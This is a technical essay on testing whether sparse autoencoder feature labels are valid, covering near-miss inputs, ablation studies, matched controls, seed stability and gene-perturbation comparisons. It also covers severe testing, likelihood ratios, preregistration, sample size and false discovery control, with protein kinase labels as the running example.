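Researchers studying language models can write near-miss inputs themselves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that fire much more strongly on worked-out reasoning than on ordinary text. They took the top 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words or phrases that activated it most into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations with the main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

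Ma and colleagues then took 248 features that had passed this test and asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to find counterexamples. It guessed what each feature responded to, wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the maximum activation, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5%. All 248 features failed this second test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

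This is strong evidence against "reasoning" as a literal label for these features. But the search ran for up to ten rounds per feature and was designed to find exceptions, so it doesn't show how often those exceptions occur in ordinary text. Such a search would also find exceptions for the HRD histidine feature, which could still be useful for finding kinases. An analyst using it that way would need its error rates on realistic inputs.

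Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAE features so often follow a simple cue. Suppose the word "wait" has a strength of 1 along one direction, while the content of the reasoning has the same overall strength but is spread across 100 directions, at about 0.1 in each. With the penalty on total activation from the opening section and λ = 0.5, the best activation for each direction is its strength minus 0.25, or zero if the strength is below 0.25. The cue therefore has an activation of 0.75, while nearly all of the content's activations are zero. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for top-k SAEs. The model is deliberately simplified, but it would also fit the Boltz-1 results, where residue type is a simple cue and structural context varies from protein to protein.

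### Inputs that fit the label but leave the feature silent

A feature can stay inactive on every near-miss input and still be a poor detector if it also stays inactive on many genuine examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them, and calculated the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

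The language model's prompt included the examples but no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. This is direct evidence that a label can contain less information than the examples it is based on.

Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten new texts, so these rates are rough estimates. A feature that really fires on 70% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer of the ten about 15% of the time. Chance could explain some of the 82 but is very unlikely to explain the 23.

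The new texts might have failed to activate a feature because they were bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Most of the failures are therefore due to the features rather than to bad imitation.

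Features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. SAEs with about 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The same trend appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. A likely cause is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's examples. The true decline could be larger or smaller, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened versions of the original texts. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs and 51% in the smaller ones.

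The correlation between this test and the standard interpretability score was only 0.24, so neither can replace the other. A protein version would need members of the labeled class that the labeler had not seen. Natural proteins with experimental annotations, held back when the label was written, are a safer source than sequences from a generative protein model. Anyone can read a generated sentence and see whether it fits the examples, but only an experiment can establish that a generated protein is a working kinase.

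## Measuring the effect of removing a feature

Dose-response curves and near-miss inputs show when a feature fires, but not whether the model uses it. An ablation tests this by removing the feature's contribution at one layer, running the later layers, and comparing the output with that of an unmodified run.

### The subtraction and the output

A feature's contribution at one position is its activation times its direction. Ablating feature *i* therefore changes the internal activity from **x** to

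$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where *z*ᵢ is the activation and **d**ᵢ the direction. In the toy example from the opening section, the activity is (3, 0.5, 2), and under the top-k rule the first feature has an activation of 3 along (1, 0, 0). Ablating it leaves (0, 0.5, 2). The 0.5 that the SAE failed to rebuild stays in place. If the analyst passed on the SAE's reconstruction instead, the 0.5 would disappear too, and the change in output would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's error.

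The analyst must also choose where in the sequence to subtract the feature. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a small ESM-2 model predicts the first residue of a protein, switched off parts of the model either at the hidden position alone or at every position. A kinase feature that fires on the catalytic loop could help the model predict a residue a hundred positions away, and the analyst would see this only by subtracting the feature at every position.

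The output is usually the loss, measured in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If an ablation halves the probability of the correct residue, the loss rises by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, whatever the probability was before.

A rise in loss on kinases is not enough to support a kinase label. Suppose that removing one feature raises the loss by 0.30 nats on kinases and 0.28 on other proteins, while removing another raises it by 0.10 and 0.01. The first feature matters more to the model, but the second has the larger effect specific to kinases (0.09 nats against 0.02). The useful number is therefore the difference

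$$\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}$$

where Δ*L*_C is the average rise in loss on inputs of the named kind and Δ*L*_¬C is the average rise elsewhere. A ratio of the two would be unstable. The researchers behind *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* started with one, and a feature scored 1,644 because the rise elsewhere was almost zero.

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives *S*, which measures how clearly the data show an effect. *S* grows with the amount of data, even if the effect stays the same size. If the difference is 0.28 nats and varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 1 nat, *S* is 1.4 with 25 sequences and 2.8 with 100. An analyst should therefore report the difference in nats along with *S*.

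A matched control shows how large a difference removing an arbitrary feature would make. Features drawn at random make a poor control because most are inactive on any one input, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing.

### Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and activation

Subtracting the whole contribution sets the activation to zero, so researchers call it zero-ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that setting a part to zero can also push later layers into states they never reach in normal operation. Mean-ablation avoids much of this by replacing the value with its average over a reference set of inputs.

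The choice between zero-ablation and mean-ablation matters less when an SAE feature is rare. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 at 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 0.08. Where the feature fires, zero-ablation subtracts 8 and mean-ablation subtracts 7.92. But if a feature is always on, with activations between 9 and 11 and a mean of 10, zero-ablation subtracts about 10 everywhere, while mean-ablation changes the activation by at most 1. For this second feature, zero-ablation measures the effect of its presence, and mean-ablation measures the effect of its variation.

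The reference set matters for the same reason. Mean-ablating a kinase feature using the average over all proteins removes most of what distinguishes kinases from other proteins. If the average is taken over kinases instead, the ablation removes only the differences among kinases, which is closer to a test of the affinity reading. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes other variants, including one that copies the value from another randomly drawn input.

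The analyst can also activate the feature where it is inactive, by adding its direction to the model's activations at a chosen strength. This tests whether the feature is enough to shift predictions toward what its label names. A feature can pass this test but fail the ablation test if other features carry the same information, because that information remains after the feature is removed. But the analyst has to choose the strength, and a large one can produce activations unlike any that occur on natural inputs.

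*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) reports a related experiment on proteins. The researchers trained a generator to write sequences that activate 30 features enriched in the proteins of one cell structure. A separate model, ProtGPS, then predicted where in the cell the new proteins would gather. For the nucleolus, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.99, compared with 0.17 for sequences written to activate 30 random features. For P-bodies, small clusters of RNA and protein, activating the enriched features lowered the score from 0.17 to 0.05, so enrichment did not correctly predict the features' effect there.

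The generator activated only about 55% to 68% of the random features, compared with 93% to 99% of the enriched features for the nucleolus, chromosomes and nuclear speckles, so the comparison was not equal. A new sequence also changes many other features at once. The result is encouraging for using sets of features as design tools, but it provides little evidence about the effect of any one feature.

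### How often strong enrichment goes with an effect

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how often a strongly enriched feature also has a specific effect. The researchers trained top-k SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small language models. They used separate parts of Wikipedia text to train the SAEs, label the features and test the ablations. They labeled each feature with the next token (a word or part of a word) most enriched where the feature fired.

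They started with the 150 most enriched features in each layer, 600 in all. They dropped 191 because the labeled token was too rare in the test text. More than half of these had the same label, "send" from the name "Townsend", which came from a single article. They dropped another four that had no suitable control, which left 405. Each remaining feature had three controls from the same layer, with similar firing rates and strengths but different labels. A feature counted as supported if *S* exceeded 1.96 and removing the feature raised the loss on the labeled token.

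Ablation supported 183 of the 405 features (45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 58%). The share ranged from 24% to 58% across layers. Strong enrichment for a token is therefore not enough to conclude that the model relies on a feature specifically to predict that token. The 45% cannot be read as the probability that a label is correct, because it applies to the most enriched features of four dictionaries, with labels much simpler than "kinase active site", and because a feature that fails may have an effect too small for the test to detect. Counting the features with too little test text as failures would lower the share to 31%.

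For the matched controls, the share was 0.005, or two in 405. This is lower than a direct comparison would give, because a control counted as supported only if at least two of the three passed. With only the first control, the rate was 0.02, close to the 0.025 expected by chance with a cutoff of 1.96. The gap is still very large, so removing an arbitrary active feature does not produce the contrast. An earlier run, before the researchers revised the method, gave similar results, 0.46 against 0.07.

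These controls don't rule out the possibility that any disturbance just before the labeled token would have hurt the prediction. A control feature with a different label seldom fires at those positions, so subtracting it removes little there. A stricter control would subtract a vector of the same length at the same positions but in a random direction.

The researchers also checked whether the test could detect an expected effect. For each labeled token, they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's internal activity most raises its score for that token. Removing this direction should hurt predictions of that token more than other predictions.

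| Layer | Features supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the features. If it missed real features at the same rate as it missed the controls, the true share would be about 44% (0.40 / 0.90), so missed effects alone would not explain most of the failures. However, the researchers built the positive controls to affect the token, and the test could miss the weaker effects of ordinary features more often.

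In the larger model, the positive controls failed, so a feature that the test did not support there may still have the effect. The features that passed remain credible because their matched controls almost never passed. The test supported 42% of features in the same layer where 93% of the positive controls had an effect in the wrong direction, which suggests that the positive controls were at least partly at fault. A gradient gives the direction in which to push, but not how much of that direction is already present to remove.

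Activating features where they were silent supported the labels of 0.65 of the 405 features. These include 162 of the 183 features that ablation supported and 100 of the 222 that it did not. For those 100, the failed ablation does not show that the feature is irrelevant to its token. Neither intervention supported the labels of 0.30 of the features. The researchers did not specify the activation test in advance or run matched controls for it, so the 0.65 is weaker evidence than the 0.45 from ablation. Adding any vector that points toward a token might help the model predict that token.

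### Why activation data do not determine the effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, a feature's effect cannot be estimated from activations and outputs without interventions, however large the dataset. Such data show how the output changes along the directions in which the internal activity varies on natural inputs. If an intervention moves the activity in some other direction, the same data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

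In their simplest example, a model's internal activity consists of two numbers that are always equal, so every input gives (*X*, *X*). The model outputs the second number and ignores the first, so changing only the first has no effect on the output. But an analyst who compares the first number with the output sees a perfect relation with a slope of 1, and wrongly predicts that raising the first number by 1 will raise the output by 1.

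The proof generalizes this. Because the two numbers are always equal, one can add any multiple *c* of their difference to the output without changing a single observation:

$$F_c(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

*F*_c equals *X* for every natural input, but raising *x*₁ alone by 1 changes the output by *c*, so the effect is 3 when *c* = 3 and −1 when *c* = −1. In a real model, Guo and colleagues add a term that is zero on the observed activity but changes along a direction in which that activity never varied. Correlations, rank tests and fitted coefficients stay the same because they depend only on the observations.

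The result concerns what an analyst can infer from the data alone. An analyst who has the model can intervene or compute a gradient instead. The result applies most directly when there are few inputs. Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which can vary in at most ten directions, so nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the observed variation. With many thousands of proteins, the activity may vary at least slightly in every direction, and the proof would no longer apply. Features that nearly always fire together would still cause much the same problem.

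Guo and colleagues compared the effect predicted from activation data with the measured effect in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming a country's language. They made the prediction with a linear probe, which fits a straight line relating the output to the strength of the feature's direction at the last position of the prompt. The median effect of a small push along that direction was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model, so the slope typically overestimated the effect by a factor of more than twenty.

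The gradient did much better. For an ablation it predicts a change in output of roughly

$$-\,z_i\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla F$$

summed over positions, where ∇*F* is the gradient of the output *F*. Among ablations that had any effect, this formula gave the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe's score is below a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last position, so it predicts no effect for a feature that fires only earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted practically nothing for 29% to 37% of the selected features although the gradient showed an effect.

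In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first in a search based on activations barely changed that probability. Removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

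One backward pass through the model yields the gradient for every feature, so using gradients to decide which of 16,384 features to ablate takes little compute. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of changing a feature only when the change is modest. When Guo and colleagues raised features to five times their highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

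### Ablations across random seeds

Many features differ between SAEs trained from different random seeds, so an effect measured in one SAE may not exist in another. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into internal descriptions. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired each feature with its closest match by direction in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

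For each pair, Li ablated the two features separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ₁ and δ₂, over 500 images:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta_2 - \delta_1\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_1\|^2}$$

An ablation counted as carrying over if ε was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half its size would just meet this threshold.

| Setting | Pairs that carried over | Features that carried over to all four other SAEs |
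|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 368 of 640 |

None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs, so the successes are not due to a lenient test. Replacing the matched feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE increased the number of passing pairs only slightly (from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6). In these models, most of the failures therefore did not occur because the effect of the ablation was split among several features of the second SAE.

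A similar direction is not enough for a similar effect, because the two features must also fire on the same parts of an image and with the same strength. At the layer where Li subtracts them, the same kind of error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favorable *r*, the error cannot fall below 1 − (*c*ρ)², so it stays above 0.25 unless *c*ρ is at least 0.87. The cutoff of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used to call a feature shared is thus far too low to guarantee that two features do the same thing. This calculation doesn't require running the later layers, and it predicted the result of the full test correctly for about 99% of pairs.

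It is still unknown whether labels carry over too. Li named features after everyday objects outlined in the images, and more than nine in ten features matched no object well enough to get a name. Among the few pairs in which both features had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs whose ablations carried over and in 29 of the 30 pairs whose ablations did not. The sample is small and covers only easily named features, but it suggests that two features can share a label and have different effects.

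The 12% and 70% figures can't be assumed to hold for a protein model, since the share varied so much between layers of a single image model. An analyst who wants to claim that a protein model uses a kinase feature can repeat Li's comparison with a few extra SAEs.

### Comparison with real gene perturbations

Biologists have turned down thousands of genes one at a time in real cells, so models of single cells can be compared with experiments in a way that language models cannot. Geneformer, one such model, takes a list of a cell's active genes, ordered by activity. Kendiukhov chose 50 of its features with good pathway labels and zero-ablated each in 200 cells. He then compared how much the model's scores changed at genes in the labeled pathway and at all other genes. The change at the pathway genes was larger by a median factor of 2.36, and by a factor of more than 2 for 30 of the 50 features.

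This is weaker evidence for the labels than it looks. The labels come from the 20 genes on which each feature fires most strongly, and ablation directly changes the model's activations only where the feature fires, so a larger change at those genes is likely whatever the feature represents. A better comparison would use genes that are outside the pathway but on which the feature fires equally strongly. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, which means no specificity, but the test was not fair because Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same activity level.

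Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared ablations with the real perturbations directly. The method has three steps:

1. Ablate a feature and record which features in later layers become stronger or weaker.
2. Pair the top genes of the ablated feature with the top genes of each affected feature. Each pair is a prediction that turning down the first gene will raise or lower the activity of the second.
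3. Compare these predictions with measurements from cells in which researchers had turned down the first gene.

The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs. The correlation between the predicted and measured sizes was 0.038, which is clearly different from zero with so many pairs but too weak to be useful. For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets responded more often than other genes at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would give about 30 such genes.

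Even the 56.4% may overstate the agreement, because 50% is the right baseline only if increases and decreases are equally common. About 80% of the effects between Geneformer features were decreases. If 80% of the gene predictions were also decreases, and 60% of the measured changes were, then predictions paired with measurements at random would agree in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases. Shuffling the gene pairs would give a proper baseline.

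The features do respond to real perturbations. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which researchers had turned down one of 100 genes, and at least one feature changed for 92 of the genes. But as described earlier, those features seldom corresponded to the genes that the perturbed gene regulates.

Kendiukhov reasonably attributes the poor agreement to the model, but the two operations also differ in ways that would reduce agreement even with a better model. Turning down a gene reduces one product, and the cell then adjusts over time. Ablating a feature removes a pattern shared by many genes, at one layer of the model and for a single snapshot of the cell. A label such as "DNA repair" can therefore accurately describe what the model uses a feature for and still be a poor basis for predicting what happens when a biologist disables a repair gene.

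Choosing features by their labels can also miss the ones that affect the model most. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated all 4,065 active features in one Geneformer layer. Of the 20 features that affected the most others, 40% had no biological label. Removing several features together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, which fits features that feed into the same later computation. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but if one feature could stand in for another, removing both should have more effect than the sum. The result therefore gives no evidence that backups were hiding the effects of single ablations.

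### Labels that predict the same effect

A large and specific effect can still be consistent with several labels. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

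Ablating up to 54 features that ranked high on both lists reversed as many as 27% of the answers. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and ablating random features reversed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested 28 of them on the other half, ablation reversed 12% of the answers for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1% for random features, so the shared features had a much smaller advantage over the probe-only ones.

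In a test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues reasonably infer that the features supply evidence for "True". But this result could occur whether the features represent the truth of a statement or merely favor the word "True". Asking the model whether each statement is false would help distinguish these possibilities, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be a different word.

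The kinase label has the same problem. Suppose an analyst hides one residue at a time in ordinary kinases, ablates the feature at every position, and records the rise in loss. If the model uses the feature to predict what the feature responds to, the six readings imply different patterns:

| Reading | Hidden residues whose prediction should suffer most |
|---|---|
| Histidine | The histidine's neighbors, including the aspartate of the HRD motif |
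| Fold | Buried residues throughout the kinase domain |
| Pocket | Residues that line the ATP pocket |
| Competence | Residues needed for phosphate transfer, including the same aspartate |
| Affinity | Residues that line the ATP pocket |
| Family | Residues that distinguish this family from other kinases |

Suppose the loss rises by 0.80 nats at the aspartate, 0.10 at the residues lining the pocket, and 0.05 or less everywhere else. A rise of 0.80 nats means the aspartate's probability falls to 45% of its earlier value, for example from 0.90 to 0.40. This pattern of losses counts against the fold, pocket, affinity and family readings, but both the histidine and competence readings predict it. Neither a larger effect nor more kinases of the same kind would distinguish these two readings. Testing the pseudokinase HER3 could, because they differ on whether the feature fires on it.

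## Setting thresholds before the test

Running the model on HER3 separates the histidine and competence readings only if the analyst has already decided how strong an activation counts as firing. Suppose the feature's activation is between 4 and 9 on ordinary active kinases and 1.5 on HER3. If the threshold is 1, the feature fires on HER3, which the histidine reading predicts; if the threshold is 3, it doesn't fire, which the competence reading predicts. An analyst who picks the threshold after seeing the 1.5 can report a success for either reading.

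### How a label survives any result

The same laboratory results can also support opposite conclusions, depending on the activation cutoff. Suppose a biochemist measures ATP binding in ten uncharacterized proteins with activations of 1 to 10, and the proteins at 2, 5, 6 and 9 bind ATP. With a cutoff of 4, binding is twice as common among proteins above the cutoff (three of six) as among the others (one of four). With a cutoff of 6, it is half as common among proteins above the cutoff (one of four) as among the others (three of six).

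If no cutoff gives a significant result, the biochemist can switch from ATP binding to phosphate transfer, or drop the proteins that were hard to purify. Five cutoffs, three measures and two rules for dropping proteins give 30 possible analyses. If the feature were unrelated to all three measures and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Analyses of the same proteins overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The biochemist could do all this honestly and give a decent reason for each choice.

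### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper described the problem in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. Measurements during the 1919 eclipse could easily have contradicted this prediction, but they were much closer to Einstein's value than to Newton's. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which used feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Because the theory fits both actions, it predicts neither. A feature label likewise predicts nothing if its cutoff can be adjusted to fit the result.

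The psychologist Paul Meehl warned in "Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics" (1967) that better instruments and larger samples make a test easier to pass when a theory predicts only the direction of a difference, as theories in psychology usually did. Two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything, so a large enough study will find some difference, and a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time. In physics, the same improvements make the test harder to pass, because a theory that predicts a specific value has to match a more precise measurement.

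Suppose the true difference between two groups of proteins is 0.1 standard deviations, and a worthless label has an even chance of predicting its direction. With 50 proteins per group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the label passes about 7% of the time. With 5,000 per group, it passes 50% of the time. This problem is especially likely with features because a model can process millions of sequences. Kendiukhov's correlation of 0.038 between predicted and measured gene effects is an example.

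Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test of a claim severe if it would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim had there been one. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes the idea, a claim gains credibility by passing such a test. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) relates severity to a low false-positive rate and high power (the chance of detecting a real effect), but adds that Mayo's full concept also depends on which error the test can detect. For example, a test on 100 ordinary kinases and 100 random proteins is a severe test for random firing, because it would almost certainly expose a feature that fired at random. But it would almost never expose a feature labeled "active site" that actually tracked the kinase fold, so passing it is no evidence against the fold reading.

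*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that searching through analyses inflates the false-positive rate under Mayo's approach, but not if we judge only the inference a researcher formally reports. The distinction is coherent, but it is little help to a biochemist with a fixed budget, who needs to know how often the whole procedure, including the search, leads to a worthless experiment.

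### Risk as a likelihood ratio

Popper called a theory that passes a risky test corroborated, and *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) notes that he explicitly distinguished corroboration from a probability of truth. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says Popper was wrong about this and explains the value of risky predictions in terms of probability. The second view is more useful here because anyone deciding whether to pay for an experiment needs some idea of the odds.

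The riskiness of a prediction can be expressed as a likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{predicted result} \mid \text{favored reading})}{P(\text{predicted result} \mid \text{strongest rival})}$$

A successful prediction multiplies the odds of the favored reading against the rival by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the result looks.

An analyst might read the Evo 2 prophage feature as "complete prophage", with "genes for insertion" as the strongest rival reading. The feature should fire on verified prophages under either reading, so even ten successes out of ten have a likelihood ratio of about 1. Integrative conjugative elements have insertion genes but are not prophages, so the analyst tests ten of them and predicts that the feature will fire on at most two. If the favored reading is true and the feature fires by mistake on 10% of such elements,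 the prediction has a 93% chance of succeeding. If the rival is true and the feature fires on half of them, because their insertion genes vary, the chance is 5.5%. A success therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 17 toward the favored reading, while three or more firings shift them by a factor of about 13 toward the rival.

These probabilities are judgments, and the ratio is sensitive to them. If the rival reading implied that the feature fires on only 30% of the elements, the same success would give a ratio of just 2.4. The analyst should therefore record the assumed rates with the prediction, ideally after asking someone who prefers the rival reading.

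### What to commit to

A prediction is fixed once another person could score it without asking the analyst anything. Fixing a prediction takes eight commitments. The example is a feature labeled "heat-stable nanobody", and all the numbers are invented.

| Commitment | Example |
|---|---|
| Input population | Nanobodies at most 80% identical to any that the labeler saw |
| Firing threshold | Activation above 2 at any residue |
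| Measure | Melting temperature, by one named method |
| Smallest effect that counts | 3 °C between proteins that activate the feature and proteins that don't |
| Result that refutes | A 90% confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely below 3 °C |
| Sample size | 63 proteins in each group |
| Exclusions | Proteins whose yield is too low to measure |
| Instrument check | A reference nanobody melts within 1 °C of its known temperature in every batch |

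Unstable proteins often give low yields, so excluding low-yield proteins removes many of the worst results. If the feature fires on many unstable proteins, the remaining ones could make it look like a good detector of stability. The analyst should record how many proteins drop out of each group and decide before the test how large an imbalance would invalidate the comparison.

The plan also needs a date that others can trust. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, requires developers to state what evidence could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party would suit a laboratory that doesn't want competitors to see its candidate proteins.

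### Sample size and equivalence

The 63 proteins per group come from a standard formula. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements within a group and δ is the smallest effect that counts. With σ = 6 °C and δ = 3 °C, *n* is 62.8, which rounds up to 63. Halving δ to 1.5 °C would quadruple the requirement to about 252 proteins per group, so the smallest effect that counts largely determines the cost of the experiment. The formula treats proteins as independent. If many come from the same family, the experiment needs more of them.

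With 63 proteins per group, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/63), or about 1.07 °C, so a measured difference above 2.1 °C is significantly greater than zero. This happens 80% of the time if the true difference is 3 °C and 2.5% of the time if it is zero, which gives a likelihood ratio of 32. But the 2.5% applies only if the rival reading predicts no difference. A rival might instead predict a small difference, for example because the feature tracks a residue that is slightly more common in stable nanobodies. If it predicts 1 °C, the same result has a probability of 15%, and the ratio falls to about 5.

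An equivalence test can show that an effect is negligible, which a nonsignificant result alone cannot. Suppose the measured difference is 0.5 °C. The analyst tests whether it is significantly below +3 °C and significantly above −3 °C, each at the 5% level. The difference is 2.5/1.07 = 2.3 standard errors below the upper threshold and 3.5/1.07 = 3.3 above the lower one, and both exceed the required 1.645. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, −1.3 to 2.3 °C, lies entirely between −3 and 3 °C, so the effect is too small to matter by the standard the analyst set. With only 15 proteins per group, the same difference would have an interval of about −3.1 to 4.1 °C, which is compatible with either a useful or a harmful feature.

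An equivalence test has its own sample-size requirement. If the true difference is zero, a test with 63 proteins per group would establish equivalence about 75% of the time, and 80% power would require 69 per group.

A large study can find a difference that is statistically significant but too small to support the claim. With 1,000 proteins per group, a measured difference of 1 °C would be nearly four standard errors above zero, but the upper end of its 90% interval would be about 1.4 °C. The plan in the table avoids Meehl's problem by counting this result as a refutation.

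*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) sets out a similar rule in a registered plan. Its central prediction is that instructions to reason will reduce performance under a particular kind of uncertainty. The prediction fails if the effect very probably goes the other way, or if performance drops by less than three percentage points. A drop between three and six points is inconclusive. This middle band is worth copying, because without it an analyst will be tempted to count a weak result as a success or a failure.

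### Searching thousands of features

All of this assumes that the analyst has picked one feature. If an analyst tests all 16,384 features in a dictionary at the 5% level, about 819 will pass even if none is related to the property. If 300 features are related to it and the test has 80% power to detect each one, the search will find about 240 of them along with about 804 false positives, so about 77% of the discoveries will be false.

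The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so a result here needs a *p*-value below about 0.000003 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5% but misses many real effects. When a few false positives are tolerable, researchers usually control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false.

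Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with a technique called knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the property. A regression then predicts the property from the features and copies together. Each feature gets a score *W*, the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's. A feature that adds nothing is equally likely to beat its copy or lose to it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the lowest cutoff *t* for which

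$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le q$$

where *q* is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled as positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of those, with a cutoff of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or lower.

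The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure, so any one set of 129 discoveries could contain more than 13 false ones. Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers report "at most 10%" for a particular set is therefore too strong. The guarantee also requires copies that closely imitate the real features. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. Because of this mismatch, even the average share of false discoveries could exceed 10%.

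Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. The test may have missed weak effects, and a feature that duplicates another can fail because it adds nothing new. The reported 5.4-fold separation between selected and rejected features adds no evidence, because a cutoff on *W* automatically puts the high scores on one side. The preselection is the biggest drawback for biology, because a feature for a rare catalytic site has a low average activation and would never reach the test.

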